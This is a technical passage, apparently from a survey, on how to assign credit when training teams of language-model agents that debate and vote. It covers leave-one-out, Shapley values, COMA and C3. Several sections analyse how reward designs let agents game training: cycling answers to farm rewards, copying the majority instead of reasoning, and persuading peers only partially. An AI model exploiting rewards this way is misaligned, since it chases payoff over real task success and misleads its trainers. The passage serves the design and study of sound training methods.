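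The rewards also stop telescoping if the reward u for correcting an answer differs in size from the penalty v for spoiling one. If u is larger, the agent gains u − v each time it switches from a right answer to a wrong one and back, so it again has an incentive to repeat the cycle.

Describing the reward in the prompt does not replace training. In an experiment in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, the system prompt promised debating agents a fixed payoff for each right answer and asked them to maximize their payoff. In many cases, the agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they did without the promise.

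Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, use a more elaborate price list. They leave the language models alone and train a small network that decides which of the previous round's responses each agent reads. For each agent, the network goes through the responses one at a time, the agent's own first, and keeps or drops each one. The reward depends on whether the agent's answer was right before and after that choice:

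| Agent's answer | Response kept | Response dropped |
|---|---|---|
| right → right | k·a | a |
| right → wrong | −2a | – |
| wrong → right | +2a | – |
| wrong → wrong | −a/(N−1) | −a/(N−1) |

N is the number of agents. The scale a is 1 for the first set of choices and 1.5 for the second, because later choices are closer to the final vote. The coefficient k ranges from −1 to 1, and the main experiments set it to 1. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages quick repairs but keeps late ones worthwhile. With three agents and no discounting, two failed choices followed by a repair give a total reward of −a/2 − a/2 + 2a = a.

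An agent's incentive depends on the gap between the two rewards it could get from the same starting point, so breakages weigh more than repairs even though both are set at 2a. An agent that is right gains a if it stays right and loses 2a if it becomes wrong, a gap of 3a. With three agents, one that is wrong gains 2a if it becomes right and loses a/2 if it stays wrong, a gap of 2.5a. Breakages therefore weigh 1.2 times as much as repairs, which would lower the break-even accuracy in the refining example from 75% to 71%. Agents also gain a for every further choice while they stay right, so an early repair earns more than a late one, whereas timing makes no difference under the telescoping rule.

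With three different commercial and open models discussing over three rounds, the trained network scored 68.2% on MATH-Hard (the hardest level of MATH), 68.7% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and 66.3% on MMLU-Pro. When every agent read everything, the scores were 65.7%, 67.5% and 63.7%, at almost the same cost. Each test had only 100 questions, and the differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

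Ye and colleagues then varied the reward on MATH-Hard, using a newer version of one model. The full set of reward amounts gave 65.2% and a plain +1 or −1 gave 64.3%, with spreads of about three points, so there is little evidence that the finer amounts matter. A reward from MasHost, an earlier system that also rewards changes of state, gave 61.7%.

The coefficient k had a larger effect. At k = 0, an agent that is already right receives a reward of 0 for reading another response and a reward of a for ignoring one. The network then kept an average of 9.2 of the 18 possible responses, down from 15.8, and accuracy fell to 59.5%. Rewarding an agent for already being right is therefore less risky than rewarding it more for ignoring its peers.

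### Improvement over other agents' answers

A local term needs a starting point, but some agents have no earlier answer of their own. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses other agents' answers instead. Three "generators" answer a mathematics problem independently. Three "critics" then read the problem and all three answers, and each writes a new answer. All six agents use the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with its own small set of added weights trained separately.

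The generators train first, each on its own 7,500 problems. A right answer earns 2, and a length term of up to half a point either way favours shorter answers. The critics earn the same reward, from which the trainer subtracts twice the generators' average accuracy on that problem. If c is the critic's correctness, $\bar{g}$ the generators' average and ℓ the length term, the critic's advantage is

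$$A = 2(c - \bar{g}) + \ell.$$

Leaving out the length term, the possible values are:

| Generators right | Advantage of a right critic | Advantage of a wrong critic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | −1.33 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

A critic that answers correctly receives the largest reward when all three generators were wrong and no reward when all three were right. Pulici and colleagues call this reward a counterfactual advantage and argue that it trains critics to correct the consensus instead of repeating it.

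The last column casts doubt on that argument. In every row, the critic's reward is 2 higher when it is right than when it is wrong, because the generators have finished before the critic starts. Their accuracy is therefore a baseline, and subtracting it doesn't change the expected update. Unlike GRPO's formula, this one takes its baseline from other agents and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which can change the noise and the weight each problem gets. Pulici and colleagues did not analyze the effect on noise. To favour rescues, a trainer would have to multiply the critic's reward by a number that grows as more generators fail.

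Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and ten seeds, the trained agents scored 41.9%, compared with 39.9% for the untrained model in the same six roles, a statistically significant gain (p < 0.001). The score is the average accuracy of the three critics, without a vote, so it measures individual answers and not a group decision. The trained generators alone scored 36.7% and the untrained model alone 36.1%, so about 1.4 of the 2 points come from the critics' round.

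The evidence that the counterfactual part caused the gain is weaker. Critics trained with the ordinary GRPO advantage scored 41.1%, only 0.8 points lower, and this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.095). Pulici and colleagues concede this and point to the critic improvement rate, the share of questions on which the critics corrected the generators' consensus. Critics trained with the counterfactual advantage had a rate of 19.6%, the highest of ten models, compared with 18.5% for the untrained model. But Open-RS2, a version of the same base model not trained as a critic, reached 19.3%. The comparison also omits the critics trained with ordinary GRPO, whose rate is needed to tell whether the counterfactual part made the difference.

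Two models given full training on much more data scored higher in the same protocol, at 43.1% and 44.3%. The six answers use about 34,000 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues have not compared the method with plain voting using the same number of tokens.

### Reasoning and copying earn the same

The local term depends only on whether an agent's answer was right before and after a revision. In the cube problem, an agent that opened with 18 gets +1 whether it works through the factorization and finds 31 or accepts 31, without checking any steps, from the agent that already has it.

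An agent can increase its reward by copying its peers even if it cannot judge reasoning at all. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each right 60% of the time and independently of the others, and both peers disagree with one agent. The probability that the peers are right and the agent is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the probability of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096, so the peers are right in 60% of such disagreements. If the agent concedes, it receives +1 in 60% of cases and −1 in 40%, an average of +0.2. Conceding doesn't change the group decision, because the peers already had the majority, and habitual copying makes agents' errors coincide.

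Park and colleagues recorded whether the majority of an agent's peers was right when the agent changed its answer. Without extra incentives, 22.9% of cases were repairs made while the majority was right, and 12.4% were repairs made while it was wrong. About 65% of repairs could therefore have come from following the majority. Some of those agents may well have understood the argument they adopted, but the counts don't distinguish them from agents that only followed the majority.

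They also tried rewarding the two kinds of repair separately. The first incentive rewarded agents for moving to a right answer that the majority already held and penalized them for leaving it. When the majority was right, breakages fell from 5.3% to 2.7% of cases, but repairs did not increase. The second incentive rewarded agents for reaching the right answer when the majority was wrong and penalized them for losing it. Under a wrong majority, repairs stayed at 12.4% and breakages at 5.6%.

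A trainer can also make copying less useful by changing what the agent reads. In one version of their method, Liu and colleagues show the model two responses, one with its most common answer and one with its second most common. Each answer appears once and the order is random, so counting votes or always choosing the first response doesn't help. The model can still favour the answer it tends to give anyway, but otherwise it has to compare the reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 61.6% after discussion with this version and 60.0% with randomly paired responses. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 35.8% with both.

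## Computing the group term in a vote

An agent that copies the majority can earn the local term without affecting the group decision. The group term rewards an agent only for affecting that decision, so the trainer has to work out how the group would have decided without the agent. This is easiest when the agents answer independently and vote at once, because removing one agent doesn't change the others' answers. The trainer can delete that agent's vote and recount, with no extra model calls. After a discussion, the others' final answers may depend on what the removed agent wrote, so deleting its vote may not give the decision the group would have reached in its absence.

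### From difference rewards to COMA

The idea behind the group term predates language models. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, considered large collections of programs that each maximize a payoff of their own, and asked which payoffs make the whole collection perform well. The difference reward that Devlin and colleagues combined with shaping grew out of this work. Its general form is

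$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i).$$

G is again the performance of the whole system, z is what all the agents do, and $z_{-i}$ leaves out agent i. $c_i$ is a fixed action, often doing nothing, that replaces agent i's own. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, compares the result to the change in performance if the agent "had never existed". They named it the wonderful life utility after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would be without him.

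The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's behaviour that raises its reward raises the system's performance by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that this holds whatever fixed action the designer chooses. The subtraction also removes much of the variation in an agent's reward that the other agents cause, so each agent can see the effect of its own actions more clearly.

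In a vote, G is 1 if the majority is right and 0 if it is wrong, and "doing nothing" means casting no vote. The group term is then a difference reward, G with agent i's vote minus G without it. The subtracted value doesn't depend on agent i's answer, so it is a policy-gradient baseline. On average, the group term therefore pushes an agent in the same direction as the shared reward, which Li and colleagues prove for independent voters. Any advantage of the group term over the shared reward has to come from lower noise.

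Wolpert and Tumer also proposed subtracting the average over the actions the agent might have taken, instead of the result of one fixed action. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues used the same idea in COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent policy gradients), a method for training teams of neural networks, which they tested on combat in the video game StarCraft. COMA gives agent i the advantage

$$A_i(s, u) = Q(s, u) - \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (u_{-i}, u_i')\big).$$

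A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate Q(s, u), the expected total reward when the agents take the joint action u in state s. The sum runs over every action $u_i'$ available to agent i, each weighted by the probability that the agent would choose it given its observations, $h_i$. The other agents' actions stay fixed.

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and its two peers disagree, so that its vote decides. The average result is 0.8, and COMA's advantage is +0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. Computing that average means summing over the agent's possible actions, which is easier for a game unit with a short list of moves than for a language model that can write an enormous number of different responses. Because the vote depends only on the final answer, the sum can be taken over answers instead, but the trainer would still have to sample the model many times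 to estimate how likely each answer was. Deleting the agent's vote, rather than averaging over its possible answers, avoids this sampling.

### Three agents and two possible answers

With three agents, a yes-or-no question and a coin flip for ties, there are only four cases.

| Right votes | Group decision | Each right agent's group term | Each wrong agent's group term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | right | 0 | – |
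| 2 | right | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | wrong | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | wrong | – | 0 |

If the group votes two to one for the right answer, the group terms are the same as in the earlier MPDF example. If it votes two to one for a wrong answer, removing one wrong vote would leave a tie and a 0.5 chance of success, so each wrong agent's group term is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The right agent's group term is 0, because the group fails with or without its vote.

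Other tie rules change these amounts. If a tie counts as a failure, each right agent in a two-to-one success earns +1, and no agent is penalized in a two-to-one failure. If a tie counts as a success, each right agent in a two-to-one success earns 0, and each wrong agent in a two-to-one failure gets −1. Under the alphabetical rule described earlier, which of these two schemes applies varies from question to question.

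These tie rules differ only in the number the trainer subtracts from the reward, so they all give an agent the same average training update. When the other two agents disagree, a right answer always earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one, and when they agree, the agent's answer makes no difference to its reward.

That number does affect the noise. Suppose all three agents are right 80% of the time and training can change only that probability. Every row below gives an agent the same average push towards being right. The last column shows how much the push varies from one vote to the next.

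| Rule when the other two disagree | Agent right | Agent wrong | Variance of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie counts as wrong | +1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Coin flip | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| COMA's average | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.94 |
| Tie counts as right | 0 | −1 | 1.50 |

A shared reward minus its average has a variance of 1.43. Deletion with a coin flip therefore needs a little over a quarter as many votes to measure the push equally well, but counting ties as right removes the whole advantage. Under that rule, an accurate agent learns only from its mistakes, which are rare, so its updates are large and infrequent. For agents that are right only 20% of the time, the ranking of the two extreme rules reverses. Li and colleagues derive a formula for the least noisy baseline, which for a split vote gives 1 − p for an agent of accuracy p. Here the baseline is 0.2, which would reduce the variance to 0.22.

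Some tie rules also make the group term depend on the order of the agents. For example, a program may count the answers of agents A, B and C in that order and settle ties in favour of the answer it counted first. If only C is wrong, deleting A or B leaves a right answer first, so A and B both get 0. If only A is wrong, deleting B or C leaves A's wrong answer first, so B and C both get +1. A trainer can avoid this by scoring a tie as the average of the tied answers' scores, which also avoids the randomness of a coin flip.

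Open-ended questions allow more than two answers, so wrong votes can differ from each other. In the first round of the cube problem, before any discussion, the agents answered 18, 1001 and 31. If ties are broken at random, the group is right one time in three. Deleting the correct vote, 31, lowers that to zero, so the right agent gets +1/3. Deleting either wrong vote raises it to one half, so each wrong agent gets −1/6. If the two wrong agents had agreed, each would have gotten −1/2 and the right agent would have gotten zero.

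### How often one vote decides

An agent is pivotal if its answer changes the group decision, given everyone else's answers. Take 2m + 1 agents who answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a probability p of being right. One agent's vote decides only if the other 2m split evenly, with m right and m wrong. Any particular split of this kind has probability $p^m(1-p)^m$, and there are $\binom{2m}{m}$ ways to choose which m agents are right, so

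$$P(\text{pivotal}) = \binom{2m}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^m.$$

| Accuracy of each agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48.0% | 34.6% | 23.2% |
| 80% | 32.0% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

The 48-point and 23-point gaps in the earlier shared-reward example come from the same formula. Under both a shared reward and the group term, an agent's average push is the probability that its vote decides the outcome. Deleting votes makes this push easier to measure but cannot make it larger.

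The learning signal therefore weakens as teams grow or become more accurate. At 80% accuracy, every two extra agents multiply the chance of being pivotal by less than 0.64. The push is smaller with nine agents than with three, and with coin-flip ties, measuring it with the same relative precision takes about 8.5 times as many votes. Each vote also takes three times as many model responses. In a team of nine, agents can learn from the group term only when the vote is five to four, which happens 8% of the time, because otherwise the term is zero for everyone.

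When nine independent agents are each 80% accurate, their majority vote is right 98% of the time, so making one of them slightly better really does add little to the group's accuracy. But the trainer wants to improve all nine, and each agent's reward is calculated as if the other eight will stay as good as they are.

Real questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose the agents are right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% on the other half, which still averages 80%. With nine agents, a vote is pivotal 0.04% of the time on an easy question and 19% of the time on a hard one, so nearly all the learning comes from the harder half. A trainer can save computation by choosing questions that the agents get right about half the time. Very hard questions don't help, because the formula gives the same result for 20% accuracy as for 80%.

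When all the agents answer correctly, each gets a group term of zero, even though the group has done exactly what the trainer wants. With three agents that are each 80% accurate, this happens in 51% of votes. Zero is correct for each agent individually, since the group would still have been right if any one of them had been absent, but it leaves out what the agents achieved together.

### The Shapley value on the same votes

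The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives credit for joint success by imagining that the group assembles one agent at a time. Each agent's credit is the change in the group's result when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With n agents there are n! orders, and agent i's credit is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \Big( v(B_\sigma \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\sigma) \Big),$$

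where σ runs over all the orders, $B_\sigma$ is the set of agents already present when i joins, and v gives the result that a set of agents would achieve alone. Leave-one-out keeps only the comparison where i joins last.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Shapley value as a training reward for teams of language models, but reports no experiments. The paper lists three properties in its favor: agents with equal effects get equal credit, an agent with no effect gets none, and the credits add up to the group's result.

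Suppose A and B are right, C is wrong, and an empty group scores 0. In two of the six orders in which the agents can join, A joins first and raises the result from 0 to 1. In two others, A joins second, adding nothing after B but 0.5 after C, because it turns a wrong decision into a tie. In the last two, A joins B and C, who are tied, and adds 0.5 each time. A's total is 3.5, which averages to 7/12 over the six orders. C lowers the result only in the two orders where it joins a single right agent and creates a tie. It loses 0.5 in each, so its average is −1/6.

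| Right votes | Leave-one-out: right agent | Leave-one-out: wrong agent | Shapley: right agent | Shapley: wrong agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | – | 1/3 | – |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 7/12 | −1/6 |
| 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The Shapley value gives an agent positive credit when the group is unanimously right or when the agent is right but outvoted, and negative credit when the agent is wrong but the group is right. The average difference in credit between being right and being wrong also shrinks more slowly as agents are added. At 80% accuracy, it falls from 0.61 with three agents to 0.28 with nine, while under leave-one-out it falls from 0.32 to 0.046.

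These gains come from rewarding an agent for being right even when its vote cannot change the group decision. A right answer earns 1/2 more than a wrong one when the other two agents agree, and 5/6 more when they disagree. For three agents, the Shapley value therefore equals half the agent's own correctness plus a third of its leave-one-out term, plus an amount that doesn't depend on its answer. The two-part reward also combines these two quantities, in different proportions, because its local term rewards each agent for being right. A trainer who uses both terms therefore has less to gain from the Shapley value than one who uses leave-one-out alone.

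The Shapley value also discourages duplication less than its advocates suggest. Yang and colleagues write that an agent that repeats another's work earns almost no marginal credit. But in a unanimous vote among three agents, two that copied the third would each earn 1/3, the same as the agent that did the work.

Its usual drawback is the amount of computation, because n agents form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, or 7 for three agents and 511 for nine. This hardly matters for independent voters, since a computer can recount the vote for all 511 subsets almost instantly without generating any text. But when agents build on one another's work, each subset requires another run of the system.

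### Teams with roles and teams of voters

Because the Shapley value takes so much computation, *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leave-one-out can stand in for it. The study used teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents with specialized roles, working on planning, office tasks, web research and programming, with 100 tasks per benchmark. The average correlation between the two measures' rankings of the agents was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on whether the researchers removed an agent, changed its model or rewrote its prompt. Computing the Shapley value took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens. Teams performed almost equally well whichever ranking the researchers used to choose which agents to change.

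The two measures agree partly because some agents are irreplaceable. A programming team without its coder fails whichever other agents are present, so both measures rank the coder first. When Lu and colleagues recomputed the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation between the measures for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average. *Agent That Matters* reports a similar pattern in MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company. The product manager could determine whether the result was good or bad, while the quality-assurance engineer contributed little or did harm. This paper may describe an earlier stage of the same research, so it isn't separate confirmation.

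Leave-one-out and the Shapley value agree less when agents can replace one another. In the office tasks, two of the five agents had the same role, and the second added nothing to the full team. Leave-one-out gave most agents a value near zero, while the Shapley value included what they contributed to smaller teams, and the correlation between the two measures fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Voters who all answer the same question are closer to this case than to a team with one coder. However, no team in the study chose its answer by a plain majority vote. Even the "independent" agents, which didn't communicate, returned the first successful attempt.

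In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested the effect of redundancy. Three agents worked on separate parts of a medical question, and a language model graded the combined answer against a list of criteria. Over 50 questions, leave-one-out had a rank agreement of 0.575 with the Shapley value, where 1 is perfect. The agreement fell to 0 when an identical copy of every agent was added, because each copy could do all the work of the removed agent.

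On one of their questions, leave-one-out lost credit even without copies. The full answer scored 14 points. The Shapley values were 3 for the first agent, 11 for the second and 0 for the third, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. These figures fit a case where the first two agents both covered the same six points. The Shapley value splits those points equally between them, while leave-one-out credits neither agent for them because the other would still have supplied them.

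In an alternative method from Jiang and colleagues, a language model reads a single run, traces which agents' statements support each criterion, and computes Shapley values from those links. This method reached an agreement of 0.814 with about 14 model calls per question, compared with 55 for leave-one-out and 96 for the full calculation. It is useful where removing an agent means running or grading the system again, which is unnecessary for an independent vote on a checkable question.

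Leave-one-out can also be zero in most runs and still rank the agents correctly when averaged over 100 tasks. It is less suited to training, because a policy gradient weights each run by its credit, so a run with zero credit contributes nothing to the update.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (February 2026) used leave-one-out to train a system called SHARP. A planner splits a research question into subtasks, and workers carry them out with web search and code. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model plays every role. A worker's credit is the reward for the full run minus the reward with that worker's contribution masked. This is leave-one-out, although the paper describes it as Shapley-based. The planner receives a scaled average of its workers' positive credits. Each agent's total reward is the sum of 0.9 times the shared reward, 0.9 times its credit, and 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls.

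Across four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56% and MATPO, a similar system that uses only a shared reward, averaged 30.81%. On 200 questions from MuSiQue, which require linking several facts, SHARP scored 50.76% and MATPO 47.00%. Crediting only the planner gave 47.60% and crediting only the workers gave 48.00%, so most of the gain required crediting both. The extra runs increased training time per batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

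Most credits were zero even though the agents had distinct roles. After training, 12.96% of worker calls had a positive credit and 4.40% had a negative one, while the remaining calls, about 83%, made no difference to the result. SHARP's agents still learn from those runs because the reward includes a shared part, but that part also keeps some of the noise that the credit was meant to remove.

### Training three voters on LogiQA

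The first version of *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization*, from March 2026, directly tests leave-one-out on independent voters. Li and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each with its own parameters, on LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logical reasoning questions. The agents answered without seeing one another's work, and the trainer deleted each vote in turn and recounted. Later versions of the paper study only two agents acting in sequence.

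| System | Accuracy on LogiQA |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 31.64% |
| Vote of three untrained agents | 37.02% |
| Vote after training with a shared reward | 43.47% |
| Vote after training with leave-one-out | 45.01% |

Training with a shared reward accounts for about four fifths of the improvement over the untrained vote. Leave-one-out adds another 1.54 points, or ten more right answers on the 651 test questions, which is too few to rule out chance. A modest gain is expected, because both rewards push the agents in the same direction on average and differ only in noise. With three weak agents, one agent's vote decides the result fairly often, so the experiment tests leave-one-out where its signal is strongest.

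The tie rule matters here too, but Li and colleagues say only that their voting rule is deterministic. If it breaks ties in favour of the answer listed first, the rewards depend on the order of the options or of the agents.

They also describe two ways to turn the recounts into training updates, without saying which one produced the result. One rescales each agent's leave-one-out term and compares it across several attempts at the same question. The other computes a single GRPO advantage for the group and divides it among the agents in proportion to their positive leave-one-out terms. When the group fails, removing an agent cannot lower its score of zero, so no agent has a positive term and all the shares are zero. Under this second method, the agents therefore learn only from narrow successes, and an agent whose wrong vote turns a right group decision into a wrong one receives no penalty.

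## Defining "without the agent" after agents have talked

The LogiQA agents answered alone, so the trainer could find the result without an agent by deleting its vote and recounting. In a deliberation, agent A may have persuaded agent B before the vote, so deleting A's vote would still leave A's influence on B's final answer in the count.

### Persuasion under two ways of counting

Suppose A, B and C discuss a yes-or-no question, a coin flip settles ties, and B and C would keep their first answers if A took no part. The trainer can compute A's group term either by dropping A's final vote or by rerunning the discussion without A.

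| A's answer and its effect | Right votes at the end | Group term by vote deletion | Group term by re-run without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, persuades both wrong peers | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| Right, persuades one of two wrong peers | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wrong, misleads one of two right peers | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, misleads both right peers | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When A persuades both peers, it turns a certain failure into a unanimous right decision. Vote deletion still gives A 0, because B and C now also vote for the right answer. The local term gives B and C +1 each for improving, but it gives A 0 because A was right from the start. A therefore earns nothing for persuading them. If A leaves one peer unconvinced, its own vote becomes necessary and earns it +0.5, so A earns more by persuading one peer than by persuading both. A is also penalized less for misleading both peers than for misleading one.

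Training can act on these incentives. Suppose A is right and its argument convinces each wrong peer with probability q, independently. The group is right unless both peers hold out, so its accuracy is $1-(1-q)^2$, which rises all the way to q = 1. Under vote deletion, A earns 0.5 when it convinces exactly one peer and 0 otherwise, so its expected group term is

$$0.5 \times 2q(1-q) = q(1-q).$$

If A is right and convinces each wrong peer with probability q, its expected group term is q(1−q), which is highest at q = 0.5. Training on this term would steer A towards arguments that convince each peer half the time, which makes the group right 75% of the time, compared with 100% if A always convinced them. If A is wrong and misleads each right peer with probability q, its expected group term is −q(1−q). Above q = 0.5, the penalty shrinks as A becomes more misleading, from −0.16 at q = 0.8 to −0.09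 at q = 0.9. The local term does not correct for this in either case, because A's own answer never changes.

In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), debating agents disagreed at first on 1,963 questions. On 469 of them (23.9%), the agents all agreed on a wrong answer by the third round. Vote deletion gives every agent in those 469 discussions a group term of 0, including any agent that talked its peers out of the right answer. The count doesn't separate discussions in which some agent started out right from those in which every agent started out wrong.

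### Why earlier messages need a different baseline

The result without the agent serves as a baseline, so the agent's own output must not affect it. Ben-Gal and Tong give the exact condition. Let H be everything the agent had read when it wrote its message a. The baseline B must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid H, a] = \mathbb{E}[B \mid H],$$

which means that knowing the agent's message must not change the expected value of the baseline.

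Vote deletion breaks this condition in the persuasion example. After the trainer drops A's vote, B and C are both right with probability q² and tied with probability 2q(1−q), so their expected accuracy is q² + q(1−q) = q. The trainer therefore subtracts q, which A controls through its argument. The update should increase the group's accuracy, but on average it increases the gap between the group's accuracy and the peers' accuracy, which A can widen by helping its peers less.

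Vote deletion is sound for an agent's last-round answer but unsound for every earlier message. Ben-Gal and Tong divide a system into layers, where agents in the same layer write without seeing one another's output and agents in later layers read it. Each round of a deliberation is one layer. No agent reads the last-round answers before the vote, so one agent's last answer cannot affect the others'. In a three-round MPDF discussion among three agents, peers read the results of six of the nine choices before they make their own final choice. For those six, the credit depends on whether "without the agent" means recounting the votes or re-running the discussion. Yang and Thomason leave this open in their main text.

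### Changing what the other agents read

To credit an earlier message properly, the trainer has to work out what would have happened if the other agents had read something else. The table compares the options for crediting agent A's first message when three agents each write an answer and revise it twice. The discussion itself takes nine responses.

| Method | What the trainer does | New responses | Can A's message affect the baseline? |
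|---|---|---|---|
| Vote deletion | drops A's final vote and recounts | 0 | yes |
| Blanking | empties A's first message and continues from there | 6 | no |
| Re-run without the agent | removes A entirely and continues | 4 | no |
| Message replacement | samples another first message from A and continues | 7 per alternative | no |
| Averaging | predicts the result without reading A's message | 0, but needs a trained predictor | no |

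Blanking and removing a message both test how that message affected its readers. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a team without a vote. Five copies of a model each wrote a proposal for a mathematics or science problem, and another copy, the integrator, read all five and wrote the final answer. The researchers then reran the integrator with each proposal left out in turn.

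In one materials-science problem about rolling, all five proposals ended with a wrong answer, but one that concluded with 1.73 mm contained a formula that gives the correct 7.00 mm. The integrator was right in 13 of 40 attempts when it read all five proposals, and in 0 of 20 without that one. When the researchers removed a different proposal instead, the integrator was right in 19 of 20 attempts. Both a local term and a recount of the proposals' answers would have scored all five as equally wrong.

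Such effects are hard to establish for a single message. Even with identical input and random sampling switched off, two runs of the integrator differed in correctness in 2.1% of cases for Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and 7.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Yang and colleagues picked 73 wrong proposals that had seemed to help Gemma and tested each with 20 fresh attempts. Of these proposals, 34 passed, while at most an estimated 11 to 21 would have passed by chance. The average benefit in the new attempts was about a third of the original estimate, as expected after selecting the largest effects from noisy data. For gpt-oss, only 3 of 23 passed. One re-run is therefore weak evidence about one message, though a trainer can average over thousands of re-runs.

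Yang and colleagues also compared removing a message with replacing it with neutral text of the same number of words. For the wrong proposals that had originally helped Gemma, accuracy with the proposal present was 25.5 points higher than without it, and 20.0 points higher than with neutral text in its place. About 5.5 points of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from having any text there, although both figures have wide error margins. Chen and colleagues detected no difference between an empty message and a fixed placeholder in a chain of three agents working on mathematics.

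Re-running without the agent removes all its messages. B and C can keep their first answers, which they wrote before reading anything, so only their revisions have to be new. Crediting all three agents this way takes 12 new responses on top of the original 9. With nine agents and the same two revisions each, it takes 144 on top of 27. Nothing A wrote can affect the re-run, so it is a sound baseline for every message A sent. But it gives only one number for all of them. If A misleads its peers in one round and corrects them in the next, the group may end up right both with and without A, and the resulting 0 doesn't separate the mistake from the correction.

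The re-run also changes the discussion in ways unrelated to the quality of A's messages. Each remaining agent reads one peer instead of two, and ties become more common. Some systems cannot run with a member missing. Ben-Gal and Tong find that comparing the full group with the group lacking one agent leaves the expected update unchanged, but they find no such guarantee for the comparisons between smaller groups that the Shapley value averages.

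Averaging keeps the agent in the group and asks how the discussion would have gone with a typical message from it. Ben-Gal and Tong call this retention, and it extends COMA's baseline to systems in which other agents act afterwards. If $a_{-i}$ stands for what the other agents wrote in the same round, the baseline is

$$B_i = \mathbb{E}[G \mid H, a_{-i}],$$

the group's expected reward given everything except agent i's own message and whatever came after it. A trainer can fit a model to predict this number from recorded discussions, with no extra generation. The predictor doesn't even have to be accurate. As long as it cannot see the agent's message or any later response to it, its errors leave the expected update unchanged. They do make the credit wrong as a measure of what the message was worth. A tempting shortcut is to let the predictor read the message and use the change in its prediction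 as the reward, but that loses the guarantee, because the predictor's errors then depend on what the agent wrote.

### C3: replacing one message and continuing

Chen and colleagues estimate the same average by sampling. Their method, first posted in March 2026, is called C3, for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, from May 2026, lists it as the only method in its collection that credits individual messages by changing them and observing the outcome. C3 works as follows:

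1. Run the team once and record the transcript.
2. Go back to the point just before one message, and keep everything up to that point.
3. Sample n alternative messages there from the same agent.
4. Continue from each alternative to the end c times, with all later agents writing new responses, and average the c rewards.
5. Subtract the average reward of the other alternatives.

If $\hat{Q}_j$ is the average reward after alternative j, its advantage is

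$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k.$$

Suppose A can open the discussion with four arguments, and the trainer continues the discussion four times from each. The group reaches the right answer 4, 3, 1 and 0 times, respectively.

| Argument | Average reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
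| 3 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

An argument that convinces both peers now scores higher than one that convinces them only sometimes, because the peers give a new response to it in each continuation. The number subtracted from argument 1's score comes from the other three arguments, so argument 1 cannot affect it. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting advantage is correct on average for each message.

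The proof requires the transcript to record everything that later agents will read, so that restoring the text restores the whole state of the system. Tools break this condition if they change something outside the transcript, such as a file or a database. A private memory that an agent carries between rounds also breaks it. Chen and colleagues want developers to log every tool call with its inputs, outputs and side effects, write any memory into the transcript, and record decisions about which agent acts next. The deliberation protocol of Du and colleagues easily meets the condition because each agent answers from the question and the previous round's responses.

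### How well C3 ranks messages

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on a two-agent chain built from Qwen3-4B, in which a Reasoner writes guidance and an Actor uses it to answer a mathematics problem. They sampled four alternative messages at each of 500 points and continued each message four times. For comparison, they trained a critic on 400 of these points. The critic is a small text model that reads the context and a message and predicts the reward. They kept the other 100 points for testing and ran 16 new continuations of every alternative message at those points as a reference.

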